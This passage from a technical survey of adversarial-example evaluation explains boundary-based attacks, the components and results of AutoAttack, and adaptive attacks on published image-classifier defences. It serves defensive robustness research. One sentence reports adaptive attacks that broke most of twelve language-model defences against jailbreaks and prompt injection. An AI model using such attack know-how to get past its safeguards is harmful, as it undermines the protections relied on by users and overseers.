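Chen and colleagues also found that the Boundary Attack did not work for the $\ell_\infty$ distance, so it could not test defences built for that threat model. Their own HopSkipJumpAttack became unstable against a defence that takes a majority vote over random points around the image, because the answers near the boundary varied from query to query. They had to make its binary search coarser. On Mądry's adversarially trained MNIST network, HopSkipJumpAttack succeeded on 11.0% of images at a budget of 0.3 with 50,000 queries,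 compared with 7.4% for a basic white-box attack. They recommended it as a first test for new defences, but acknowledged that a service could hinder any such attack by limiting queries near the boundary or by answering "unknown" when confidence is low.

### Following the boundary with gradients

Bethge's group later applied the same search path to white-box attacks. The attack in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2019) starts from the nearest image that the model assigns to another class, finds the boundary by binary search and follows it towards the original, using the model's gradient to choose each step.

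On the boundary, the true class and a wrong class have equal scores. The attack computes the gradient $b$ of the difference between these scores, which is perpendicular to the boundary, and treats the boundary nearby as a flat plane. It then solves a small optimisation problem to find the step that brings the image closest to the original. The new image must lie on the plane and have valid pixel values, and the step must be no longer than a set length, called the trust region. In the two-pixel example with a maximum step of 1, the search moves from (3, 4) to (3, 3), (3, 2), (3, 1) and (3, 0) without guessing. The group derived fast solvers for this problem for the $\ell_0$, $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ distances.

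Staying on the boundary helps against some kinds of gradient masking. A classifier that is 99.999999% confident at the original image may have no usable gradient there, but on the boundary two classes tie, so neither can have a probability above 50%. The method still requires the boundary to have a derivative, and a defence with a non-differentiable cleaning step would defeat it unless the attacker adapts it.

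The group tested six models on 1,000 images each and tuned the other attacks, trying up to 96 settings for Carlini–Wagner. For $\ell_\infty$, they set each perturbation budget so that the best attack left roughly 50% accuracy. The table compares the new attack with the best of the others on four of the models, counting any wrong class as a success.

| Model | Accuracy under $\ell_\infty$, best PGD variant | Accuracy under $\ell_\infty$, new attack | Median $\ell_2$ distance, best rival | Median $\ell_2$ distance, new attack |
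|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry's MNIST network | 53.4% | 49.1% | 1.59 | 1.15 |
| Mądry's CIFAR-10 network | 57.1% | 57.0% | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Logit pairing, small ImageNet images | 53.3% | 42.5% | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50, ImageNet | 50.2% | 37.0% | 0.14 | 0.13 |

On Mądry's CIFAR-10 network, well-tuned PGD was about as good as the new attack. The gain was much larger on his MNIST network, where Carlini–Wagner had only reached a median distance of 3.24. For $\ell_2$, the new attack came close to its final result after 10 to 20 queries, while Carlini–Wagner often needed several hundred. Changing the best trust region by a factor of 100 worsened performance by less than 15%, whereas changing Carlini–Wagner's learning rate by a factor of 10 worsened it by almost 50%. The starting image mattered more. Running the attack once instead of five times, with a single setting, gave results 15%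 to 19% worse. The later AttackBench comparison showed that starting images were also the weak point of the released code.

### How researchers benchmark decision-based attacks now

In 2017, Brendel and colleagues measured how small a change the Boundary Attack finds when run until it converges. Current benchmarks mostly measure how often an attack succeeds within fixed limits on the size of the change and the number of queries. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) compares 13 decision-based attacks, including the Boundary Attack, on CIFAR-10 and on 1,000 ImageNet images, one per class. An attack may use up to 10,000 queries to reach any wrong class and 100,000 to reach a chosen one. The change must stay within 0.03 for $\ell_\infty$ or 3 for $\ell_2$, and the $\ell_2$ limit is over 20 times the distance that the Boundary Attack eventually reached on ResNet-50. The benchmark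 reports the success rate and the average and median number of queries, which suits the study of attacks on real services but reveals less about a model's smallest adversarial examples.

CISA, which combines gradient information from a substitute model with the target's outputs, did best in all four settings on ImageNet. Unlike the Boundary Attack, it requires a suitable substitute model. RayS was the best of the attacks based on random search. In Zheng and colleagues' targeted attacks on defended ImageNet networks, RayS and another random-search method had success rates above 70%, while three descendants of HopSkipJumpAttack had rates around 40%. Two other gradient-estimating attacks often failed on every image. Adversarial training lowered success rates, whereas adding random noise to the input mainly raised the number of queries.

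When testing a defence, a decision-based attack is most useful as a check for gradient masking. AutoAttack uses Square Attack for this check, although Square Attack needs scores as well as decisions.

Much of the newest work develops ray search, which measures the distance from the original image to the boundary along a line, then turns the line to shorten that distance. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) adds information from substitute models and comes with code for its own method and all the attacks it compares. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) aims to speed up the search. Reaching a chosen class still takes many queries, and *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (2025) argues that estimating the boundary's shape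 wastes queries while the image is still far from the original. Its attack first changes regions of the image, guided by edges, then uses boundary-based methods for fine adjustment. *GuidedRay* (September 2026) also addresses attacks that aim for a chosen class.

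## How AutoAttack works

The attacks described so far leave many choices to the evaluator. PGD needs a step size, a number of steps and a loss, and the Boundary Attack needs a starting image and a query limit. An evaluator who chooses badly will overestimate the model's robustness. Croce and Hein blamed such errors on the lack of a protocol that worked without retuning for each defence.

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, fixes every setting in advance, so the user supplies only the model, the test images and the threat model. The program runs four attacks in turn: two versions of an improved PGD, a white-box attack that looks for the smallest change that fools the model, and a score-based attack that uses no gradients. They proposed it as the minimum test for any new defence and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack.

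### Weaknesses of ordinary PGD

Ordinary PGD uses a fixed step size, and its results depend heavily on that size. Steps that are too large make the image jump back and forth across the best point, while steps that are too small hardly move it. If a pixel may change by up to 8 brightness levels and each step changes it by 0.08, it needs 100 iterations to reach the edge of the allowed range.

PGD also does not adjust its search to the number of iterations. A run of 1,000 iterations begins exactly like a run of 100 and usually stays where the search has already settled for the other 900. The method does not check whether the loss is still rising, so it cannot react when progress stops.

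Croce and Hein tested this on adversarially trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, two from Mądry's group and two trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training. They ran PGD for 1,000 iterations with seven step sizes between 2ε and ε/100. The loss levelled off after a few iterations except with extremely small steps, which did not give better results. The number of iterations, which papers often cite as evidence of a thorough test, is therefore a poor measure of an attack's strength.

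Large logits can cause a separate problem by masking the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. Croce and Hein showed this on a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues. They divided its logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 and then ran 100 iterations of PGD. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was exactly zero and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the logits does not change the network's predictions, but it gave PGD usable gradients, and the measured robust accuracy was much lower.

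### Auto-PGD

Auto-PGD (APGD) replaces PGD's fixed step size with one that shrinks when progress slows. It starts with large steps that explore the whole allowed set, then takes smaller ones to refine the best point found. The user only has to choose the number of iterations.

Let $s^{(k)}$ be the direction of the step at iteration $k$. For the $\ell_\infty$ threat model, this is the sign of the gradient, and for $\ell_2$ it is the gradient scaled to length 1. With step size $\eta^{(k)}$ and projection $\Pi$, the update is

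$$z^{(k+1)} = \Pi\left(x^{(k)} + \eta^{(k)} s^{(k)}\right)$$

$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi\left(x^{(k)} + 0.75\,(z^{(k+1)} - x^{(k)}) + 0.25\,(x^{(k)} - x^{(k-1)})\right)$$

The first line is an ordinary PGD step. The second combines three quarters of that step with a quarter of the previous move. This technique, called momentum, stops the large early steps from reversing completely.

The step size starts at $2\varepsilon$, the full width of the allowed range. With a budget of 8, a pixel with value 100 may lie between 92 and 108. The first step of 16 moves it up to 116, and clipping brings it back to 108. If the gradient is then negative, ordinary PGD with the same step size would move the pixel to 92. Auto-PGD moves it to 108 − 0.75 × 16 + 0.25 × 8 = 98.

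At certain iterations, the checkpoints, the algorithm decides whether to halve the step size. The first interval between checkpoints covers 22% of the run. Each later one is 3 percentage points shorter than the one before, but never shorter than 6%. If $d_j$ is the length of the $j$-th interval as a fraction of the run, then

$$d_1 = 0.22, \qquad d_{j+1} = \max(d_j - 0.03,\; 0.06)$$

The algorithm rounds each checkpoint up to a whole iteration. A run of 100 iterations has checkpoints at 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. With 1,000 iterations, the first checkpoint comes at 220, so a longer run explores for longer before it starts to refine.

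The algorithm halves the step size if either of two conditions holds:

1. Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
2. The step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

The second condition catches cycles that the first one misses. Suppose the loss goes from 1.0 to 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, falls back to 1.0 and repeats. Three of every four steps raise the loss, which is exactly 75%, so the first condition does not hold even though the search is cycling.

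Whenever the algorithm halves the step size, it also returns to the point with the highest loss so far. Smaller steps limit the search to a smaller neighbourhood, so it makes sense to search around the best point found. The table shows the checkpoints for 100 iterations and a budget of 8 brightness steps. The last column gives the step size if the algorithm halves it at every checkpoint.

| Checkpoint | Steps since the last one | Steps that must raise the loss to avoid the first condition | Step size after repeated halving |
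|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 22 | 17 | 8 |
| 41 | 19 | 15 | 4 |
| 57 | 16 | 12 | 2 |
| 70 | 13 | 10 | 1 |
| 80 | 10 | 8 | 1/2 |
| 87 | 7 | 6 | 1/4 |
| 93 | 6 | 5 | 1/8 |
| 99 | 6 | 5 | 1/16 |

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD on 43 networks trained to resist $\ell_\infty$ changes. The six versions ran with or without momentum, at step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 or 2ε. Every attack had 100 iterations and five restarts. The second column below counts the networks on which Auto-PGD beat the best of the six. The third gives the average robust accuracy under PGD with momentum and a step size of ε/4, the version that most often did best. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

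| Loss | Auto-PGD better than the best PGD version | Average accuracy, PGD with momentum, ε/4 | Average accuracy, Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 32 of 43 | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 37 of 43 | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| Difference of logits ratio | 35 of 43 | 50.47% | 48.53% |

The comparison put Auto-PGD at a disadvantage, because it was measured against the best of six settings for each network, which an evaluator would not know beforehand. On Mądry's CIFAR-10 network, with the cross-entropy loss and no momentum, a step of ε/4 left 44.8% accuracy and a step of 2ε left 46.5%. On one of the networks by Wang and Zhang, the larger step was far better, leaving 61.0% accuracy compared with 69.1% for the smaller step.

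Auto-PGD did worse mostly on networks like this one, where the extreme step of 2ε worked best. Croce and Hein suspect that such defences distort the loss so badly that taking huge steps, rather like a guided random search, works better than following the gradient closely. The adaptive step gained only one or two percentage points on average. Changing the loss helped more, with accuracy under Auto-PGD falling from 54.0% with cross-entropy to 48.5% with the new loss.

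### The difference-of-logits-ratio loss

A classifier's decision depends only on which logit is largest. Adding the same number to every logit, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves every decision unchanged, so neither operation should change a good attack loss. Cross-entropy is unaffected by the addition, but it does change when the logits are multiplied.

If an image's true class has logit 5 and the other three classes have logits 3, 1 and 0, the softmax gives the true class a probability of 86%, and the cross-entropy gradient is usable. Multiplying the logits by 100 lowers the second class's probability to about $e^{-200}$, or $10^{-87}$. Networks usually compute in 32-bit arithmetic, which cannot represent a positive number below about $10^{-45}$, so the computer stores this probability as 0 and the true class's as exactly 1, and the whole gradient becomes zero.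 An $\ell_\infty$ attack uses only the sign of the gradient, so it can use a tiny gradient but not a zero one.

Carlini and Wagner's loss avoids the exponentials by comparing logits directly:

$$\mathrm{CW} = -z_y + \max_{i \neq y} z_i$$

In this example, the CW loss is −5 + 3 = −2, and it becomes positive exactly when some wrong class has a higher logit than the true one. The loss still depends on the scale of the logits, because multiplying them by 100 changes it to −200 for the same image. An extreme rescaling could therefore in principle mask the gradient.

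To remove the scale, Croce and Hein divide by another difference between logits. They write $z_{\pi_1}, z_{\pi_2}, \dots$ for the logits in decreasing order and define the difference of logits ratio (DLR) as

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

If the true class has logit 5 and the other classes have 3, 1 and 0, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying every logit by 100 gives −200/400, which is still −0.5. Adding 10 to every logit also leaves the loss unchanged, since both differences stay the same. If the true class had logit 3 and a wrong class had 5, the loss would be +0.5.

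The denominator uses the third-largest logit because the second-largest would make the loss of every correctly classified image −1, here −(5 − 3)/(5 − 3), and a constant loss has zero gradient. With the third-largest, the loss lies between −1 and 0. It rises to −0.25 if the attacker raises the second-largest logit from 3 to 4, but falls to about −0.67 if the attacker raises the third-largest from 1 to 2. Maximising the loss therefore brings one wrong class up to the true class while keeping the other wrong classes lower.

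The loss also has a form that aims at a particular wrong class $t$:

$$\mathrm{DLR}_t = -\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{\pi_1} - \frac{1}{2}(z_{\pi_3} + z_{\pi_4})}$$

In the example, the loss is −2/4.5 ≈ −0.44 for the class with logit 3 and −4/4.5 ≈ −0.89 for the class with logit 1. With the old denominator, the loss for the class with logit 1 would always be −1. Averaging the third and fourth logits avoids that, but the formula then needs a model with at least four classes, as *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) points out. AutoAttack's standard version therefore cannot run unchanged on a two-class model, such as one that separates healthy from diseased tissue.

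Across the 43 networks, the Carlini–Wagner loss was at most 5 percentage points better than DLR on any network and as much as 21 points worse. DLR still depends on gradients, so it can fail on a classifier whose output changes abruptly.

### FAB

Auto-PGD looks for the highest loss within a fixed budget. The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB) instead looks for the smallest change that alters the predicted class. Croce and Hein (2019) introduced FAB in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*. In AutoAttack, FAB succeeds on an image if the smallest change it finds fits the budget.

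FAB treats the classifier as linear near the current image, so that the decision boundary between two classes becomes a flat plane. The distance to the boundary between the true class $c$ and another class $l$ is then

$$d_l = \frac{|z_l - z_c|}{\|\nabla z_l - \nabla z_c\|_q}$$

The numerator is the gap between the two logits, and the denominator measures how fast the attacker can close it. For $\ell_2$ changes the denominator is the Euclidean length of the gradient difference, and for $\ell_\infty$ changes it is the sum of the absolute values. Suppose class A trails the true class by 2 and the denominator is 4, while class B trails by 1 and the denominator is 1. The distances are 0.5 and 1, so A's boundary is closer even though B has the higher logit. Multiplying the logits by 100 scales the numerator and denominator equally, so it doesn't change the distances. DLR is also unaffected by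 this scaling.

Each iteration then works as follows:

1. Pick the class with the nearest boundary and project the current image onto that plane, keeping all pixel values valid.
2. Project the original image onto the same plane.
3. Move to a weighted average of the two projections, with at most 10% of the weight on the second, and overshoot by 5% to make sure of crossing the real boundary.
4. If the classifier now gives a wrong class, store the image if it is the closest so far, and move 10% of the way back to the original.

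In the two-pixel example from the Boundary Attack, the original lies at (0, 0) and the classifier is wrong wherever the first value exceeds 3. Suppose FAB starts at (2, 4). Projecting this point and the original onto the boundary gives (3, 4) and (3, 0), and their weighted average with the overshoot is about (3.06, 3.6), at a distance of 4.72 from the original. The classifier is wrong there, so FAB moves back towards the original, to (2.75, 3.24). The next iteration crosses the boundary at about (3.02, 2.99), at a distance of 4.25, and further iterations continue down the boundary towards (3, 0). DeepFool also projects onto a plane but ignores the original image, so it would stop near (3, 4), at a distance of 5.

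After the last iteration, FAB searches the line between its best image and the original for the exact point where the predicted class changes, which takes three more predictions. It can also restart from random points, and it has no step size to tune.

Croce and Hein used a network by Pang and colleagues to show how much it can matter that an attack doesn't depend on the scale of the logits. At a budget of 8/255, PGD with cross-entropy left 90.2% accuracy with either of two step sizes. After they divided the logits by a million, the same attack left 12.9% with a step of ε/10 and 2.5% with a step of ε/2. FAB left 0.3% without rescaling.

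PGD was sometimes a stronger attack than FAB. On a subset of ImageNet, with ten restarts, PGD reduced average accuracy for $\ell_\infty$ to 26.9% and FAB to 27.8%. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 100 restarts, FAB reduced it to 45.5% for $\ell_\infty$, compared with 46.1% for PGD, and to 35.6% for $\ell_2$, compared with 44.9% for PGD. Part of the $\ell_2$ gap comes from an MNIST network that masks its gradients.

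The original form of FAB computes the gradient of every logit at every iteration. For an ImageNet image with 150,528 values and 1,000 classes, that is about 150 million numbers each time. The targeted version considers only the boundary between the true class and one chosen class, so the amount of computation does not grow with the number of classes. Misclassification as any wrong class still counts as a success.

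### Square Attack

FAB and Auto-PGD both fail when gradients carry no information. The fourth attack, introduced in *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019), does not use gradients. It uses random search, proposing changes to the input one at a time and keeping only those that reduce the true class's lead over the highest-scoring wrong class.

Two observations shape the proposals. Successful $\ell_\infty$ changes usually push nearly every value to the edge of its allowed range, either up or down by the full budget. And convolutional networks, which process images through small sliding filters, are especially sensitive to patches of constant colour change and to thin stripes. For the $\ell_\infty$ threat model, the attack proceeds like this:

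1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. For each stripe and colour channel, add or subtract the full budget at random.
2. Choose a square at a random position. For each colour channel, add or subtract twice the budget throughout the square.
3. Clip the result to the allowed set.
4. Query the model once. Keep the change if the true class's lead has shrunk, and stop if the class has changed.
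5. Repeat from step 2, with smaller squares as the search goes on.

Because step 2 changes values by twice the budget, every value in the square lands on the same edge of the allowed range. With a budget of 8, a value that is 8 below its original rises by 16 to 8 above it. A value already 8 above rises to 24 above, and clipping returns it to 8 above.

AutoAttack starts with squares that cover 80% of the image and halves that share after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 queries. On a 32 × 32 CIFAR-10 image, the side of the square shrinks from 29 pixels to 4, so the proposals make large changes early on and correct details later.

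The $\ell_2$ version is more complicated because the budget limits the total length of the change, so changing one region more requires changing another less. The attack picks two windows at random, removes the change from one and uses the freed budget to change the other more.

On ImageNet, Square Attack needed on average 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries than the previous best score-based $\ell_\infty$ attack. Andriushchenko and colleagues also prove that random search converges to a point where the gradient is zero if the network is smooth and the random steps are suitable. Square Attack's square-shaped steps do not directly meet the condition on steps, and the guarantee covers a variant of the attack.

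### The ensemble

The standard version of AutoAttack runs the four attacks in this order:

| Attack | Goal | Runs per image |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Any wrong class | 1 run of 100 iterations |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | One chosen class at a time | 9 classes, 100 iterations each |
| FAB, targeted | One chosen class at a time | 9 classes, 100 iterations each |
| Square Attack | Any wrong class | 1 run of up to 5,000 queries |

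The nine target classes are the wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image. They include every wrong class on CIFAR-10 and nine of the 999 on ImageNet.

Croce and Hein compared nine targeted runs with five untargeted restarts on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar set with 100 classes) and ImageNet. The targeted form of Auto-PGD with DLR was stronger in 35 of 36 cases, and the targeted form of FAB in 29 of 32. On MNIST the untargeted forms were mostly stronger, but Square Attack beat both. The ensemble includes the cross-entropy loss, despite its faults, because it is the usual choice and does best against randomised defences.

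An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. The effect is easiest to see with six invented images, all of which the classifier labels correctly before the attack:

| Image | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fooled | fooled | fooled | survives |
| 2 | survives | fooled | survives | survives |
| 3 | survives | survives | fooled | survives |
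| 4 | fooled | fooled | survives | fooled |
| 5 | survives | survives | survives | fooled |
| 6 | survives | survives | survives | survives |

The strongest single attack, Auto-PGD with DLR, leaves three of the six images correctly classified, a robust accuracy of 50%. Each of the others leaves four. Together, the four attacks leave only image 6, so the robust accuracy is 17%. Averaging the four results, which gives 63%, would be wrong because an attacker needs only one method to work on a given image.

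The paper's tests include a real case with a smaller gain of the same kind. On another of Wang and Zhang's networks, the four attacks, in the order of the table, left 69.6%, 29.7%, 29.1% and 66.8% accuracy, and the ensemble left 26.9%. Of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the network classified 217 correctly under FAB, the best single attack, but misclassified them under at least one of the others.

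Running the attacks in sequence saves time without changing this result. In the invented example, the first attack runs on all six images and fools the model on two, so Auto-PGD with DLR runs on only four images, FAB on three and Square Attack on two. On a real model, an image on which every attack fails takes about 9,700 passes through the network, counting predictions and gradient computations separately: 200 for the first attack, 1,800 for the second, 2,700 for FAB, which needs three passes per iteration, and 5,000 for Square Attack. If the first attack succeeds, the image takes at most 200.

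Croce and Hein switched AutoAttack to the targeted forms in August 2020 to make the evaluation faster, more accurate and usable with many classes, according to the program's documentation, *AutoAttack* (2020). Papers do not always use the name consistently. *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* (2022) uses "AutoAttack" only for the untargeted ensemble and calls the current standard one "Targeted AutoAttack". Two robust accuracies reported under "AutoAttack" may therefore come from different tests.

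A version that takes more computation, AutoAttack+, adds untargeted runs with five restarts. Another version, for models with a random component, averages 20 gradients at every step and runs only the two forms of Auto-PGD, without targets. FAB is unsuitable for these models because its images lie on or very near the decision boundary, where a small random change in the model can restore the correct class. Cross-entropy suits them because it keeps lowering the true class's probability after the first misclassification. Since 2021 the program has included a version for $\ell_1$ changes and automatic warnings for models that the standard test may not suit.

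It is debatable whether all four attacks are worth the computation they take. In *Less is more?* (2025), Melis, Scionis and colleagues added the attacks one at a time on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, testing three adversarially trained networks and one that masks its gradients. The table shows one of the adversarially trained networks and the one that masks its gradients, both with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

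| Attacks run so far | Images fooled, adversarially trained network | Passes per image | Images fooled, masked network | Passes per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 28.6% | 196 | 64.3% | 142 |
| + Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 32.2% | 1,440 | 75.6% | 629 |
| + FAB, targeted | 32.2% | 3,290 | 75.6% | 1,267 |
| + Square Attack | 32.2% | 6,683 | 86.5% | 1,818 |

On the other two adversarially trained networks, FAB and Square Attack together also added at most about 0.1 percentage points. Melis and colleagues therefore recommend running only the two versions of Auto-PGD on standard robust models and saving the full ensemble for models suspected of gradient masking.

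That advice requires the evaluator to know beforehand whether a defence masks its gradients, and many researchers have been wrong about their own defences. The shortened test saves about half an hour per 1,000 images on the larger network above, with a single graphics card. It is sensible for a researcher who tests hundreds of versions of a model during development, but the full test is worth the extra half hour for the final figure in a paper, because it can catch an error like the 11 percentage points that Square Attack revealed on the masked network. With these settings, FAB added a tenth of a point on one of these four networks and nothing on the others, but it was the strongest single attack on Wang and Zhang's network.

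## What AutoAttack found in published defences

A fixed ensemble is useful only if its settings also work on networks its designers did not tune it for. To check this, Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic classifiers, which always give the same answer for the same image, and on several classifiers with a random component. They used the original networks where these were public or their developers sent them, and retrained the rest with the published code. The sample leaves out some defences that outsiders could not run, because their developers did not reply or could not supply a model.

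AutoAttack reduced robust accuracy below the originally reported value for 48 of the 49 deterministic classifiers. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 classifiers and more than 30 for eight.

These drops also changed how the defences ranked. Croce and Hein tested 25 networks on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. Zhang and Xu had reported the highest robust accuracy, 68.7%, but AutoAttack reduced it to 36.45%, which put their network 17th. Wang and Zhang had reported the next highest, 66.9%, and their network dropped to 26.93% and 22nd place. A network by Carmon and colleagues, who had added extra training data to adversarial training, rose from third to first even though its accuracy fell from 62.5% to 59.53%. Seven networks with a higher reported accuracy than Mądry's adversarially trained one ended up below it.

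The new figures are still upper bounds, and for most of these networks nobody knows how far they are above the true robust accuracy. An MNIST network by Zhang and colleagues is an exception because its designers trained it for certification. Its certificates guarantee at least 93.32% robust accuracy, and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 93.96%, so the true value lies within that 0.64-point range.

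### Which attack exposed which defence

The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of six of the networks under each attack. The budget is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on MNIST.

| Network | Reported | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang, CIFAR-10 | 31.4 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| Zhang and Xu, CIFAR-10 | 68.7 | 71.40 | 37.54 | 38.99 | 66.88 | 36.45 |
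| Chan, CIFAR-10 | 15.5 | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 |
| Mądry, CIFAR-10 | 47.04 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Mądry, MNIST | 89.62 | 90.57 | 90.57 | 93.69 | 88.56 | 88.50 |
| Qin, CIFAR-10 | 52.81 | 55.70 | 52.85 | 53.28 | 60.01 | 52.84 |

The network by Pang and colleagues (2020) compares an image's features with a fixed reference vector for each class. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy barely affected it, reducing accuracy from 93.52% on unaltered images to 89.48%. An evaluator who ran only this attack would have concluded that the reported robust accuracy of 31.4% was too low. Targeted DLR and FAB, which do not depend on the scale of the logits, each fooled the network on every image. Pang and colleagues also combined their method with adversarial training, and AutoAttack reduced that version's robust accuracy from 55.0% to 43.48%. Since the method alone had 0% accuracy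 under attack, the adversarial training probably accounts for most of the remaining accuracy.

The largest drop in robust accuracy, from 64.25% to 0%, was on an MNIST network by Taghanaki and colleagues. The targeted DLR attack alone was enough to reach 0%. Even the cross-entropy attack left only 30.50%, less than half the reported figure, which suggests that the original attack was weak.

AutoAttack lowered the robust accuracy of Mądry's CIFAR-10 network only 3 points below the reported figure. Each of the three gradient attacks went below that figure on its own, and combining all four attacks lowered accuracy by just another quarter of a point compared with the best one. On his MNIST network, only Square Attack went below the reported 89.62%. Square Attack also went below the reported figures on all nine MNIST networks, but on only eight of the other 40 networks.

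The exception among the 49 is the network by Qin and colleagues, for which AutoAttack measured a robust accuracy 0.03 percentage points higher than they had reported, or three of the 10,000 test images. They had tested it with a PGD variant that used 180 restarts of 200 iterations, or 36,000 iterations per image. That is about 72,000 passes through the network if each iteration takes one prediction and one gradient, while AutoAttack needs at most about 9,700 passes per image. Here too, targeted DLR accounted for nearly all of the reduction in accuracy.

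Both forms of Auto-PGD broke the network by Chan and colleagues, but FAB and Square Attack failed badly on it. Croce and Hein had retrained this network, so part of the drop in its robust accuracy may come from differences between their copy and the original.

Across the 49 networks, targeted DLR alone reduced robust accuracy below the reported figure on 45, FAB on 39, cross-entropy on 21 and Square Attack on 17. Targeted DLR was also the most dependable, never more than 12 points behind the best single attack. Its largest gap was on a discontinuous network by Xiao and colleagues, where Square Attack did best. Cross-entropy was up to 89 points behind and FAB up to 59. On another network from Pang's group, Square Attack left robust accuracy at 88.55%, while targeted DLR reduced it to 0.01%. Targeted DLR is therefore the best choice for an evaluator with time for only one attack, but no single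 attack was reliable on every network.

### Defences with a random component

Some defences add noise or random choices to the classifier, so its answer and its gradient change from run to run. Suppose the gradient for one pixel is +1 in 12 of 20 runs and −1 in the other eight. An attack that uses a single run moves the pixel the wrong way 40% of the time, but the average over the 20 runs is +0.2, which gives the right direction. AutoAttack's version for such models therefore averages 20 gradients per step. In the 2020 tests, Croce and Hein also ran a form of Square Attack that keeps a change only if it helps on average over 20 predictions.

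A randomised defence can classify the same image differently each time, so one misclassification proves little. Croce and Hein therefore classified every attacked image five times. For each test image they kept the attack that had fooled the classifier most often, then reported the average accuracy over the five runs.

Accuracy fell below the reported value in all nine tests, and by more than 10 points in seven of them. The accuracy of a defence by Yang and colleagues, combined with adversarial training, fell from 52.8% to 26.3% on 1,000 images. Cross-entropy was the strongest loss here, narrowly ahead of untargeted DLR.

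The JEM models, by Grathwohl and colleagues, are classifiers that also learn what typical images look like. Accuracy at 8/255 fell from 47.6% to 9.92% for the version called JEM-10. Croce and Hein estimated the 47.6% from plots in a later version of the JEM paper. To get the 9.92%, they attacked a simpler version, JEM-0, and tested the resulting images on JEM-10. They did not average gradients in the attack because JEM-0's randomness had little influence. Attacking JEM-10 directly might have reduced its accuracy further.

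### Defences that AutoAttack does not fit

Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test, which doesn't settle how much more an attack designed for one particular defence could reveal. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues argued for such adaptive attacks and used them to break thirteen published defences, many of which their designers had already tested with adaptive attacks of their own.

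The argument for adaptive attacks is strongest for defences that run an optimisation on every test image, either to clean the image or to adjust the network. In a collaboration between Tübingen and DeepMind, Croce, Gowal and colleagues examined nine of these in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022). The optimisation may have no usable derivative, and its gradient may vanish or explode over many steps. Pretending that the cleaning step does nothing, as Athalye and colleagues had done with simpler defences, works less well when cleaning takes many steps. Some of these defences are also random, and one took 518 times as long to classify an image as the plain network.

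Croce and colleagues therefore chose an attack for each defence. All nine defences were less robust than their designers had reported, and four were weaker than the adversarially trained network they were meant to improve. Hwang and colleagues, for example, had reported 52.65% accuracy for their defence, but the attack reduced it to 43.8%, below the 49.3% of the network without the defence. Under the decision-based attack RayS, a defence by Alfarra and colleagues fell from 79.2% to 66.6%, the same accuracy as its underlying network. Yoon and colleagues' defence raised an ordinary network's robust accuracy from 0% to 33.7%, but they had reported 69.71%.

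Using AutoAttack did not prevent such errors. Kang and colleagues put a layer that solves a differential equation after an adversarially trained network, and AutoAttack seemed to confirm a gain of 4 points. They ran it on the complete defence, and also ran it on the network without the layer and tested the resulting images on the complete defence. But AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails, which it often does on a robust network, so most of the transferred images were unchanged. It also stops at the first misclassification, so the network without the layer misclassified the remaining images only narrowly.

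Croce and colleagues instead ran Auto-PGD with three losses on the plain network without the extra layer, pushed each loss as high as possible on every image, and transferred the results to the network with the layer. On 1,000 images, that network's accuracy was 60.9% under Kang's transfer attack and 52.2% under the new one, while the plain network's accuracy was 53.9%. Both transfer attacks used Auto-PGD, so the difference came from how the evaluators applied it.

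In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) also used adaptive attacks to break most of twelve language-model defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the twelve had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

### Testing whether an attack is strong enough

An evaluator who designs an adaptive attack still cannot tell whether a high robust accuracy comes from the defence or from a poor attack. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, proposed a check. They plant an adversarial example in a slightly altered copy of the defended network, then see whether the attack finds it. For each test image, the check works like this:

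1. Keep every layer of the network except the last, so that the network still turns images into features in the same way.
2. Draw random points well inside the allowed ball around the image, and other points exactly on its edge.
3. Train a new last layer with two classes that separates the inner points from the edge points without error, and match the scale of its logits to the original network's.
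4. Attack the new network with the method from the original evaluation, starting from the unaltered image.

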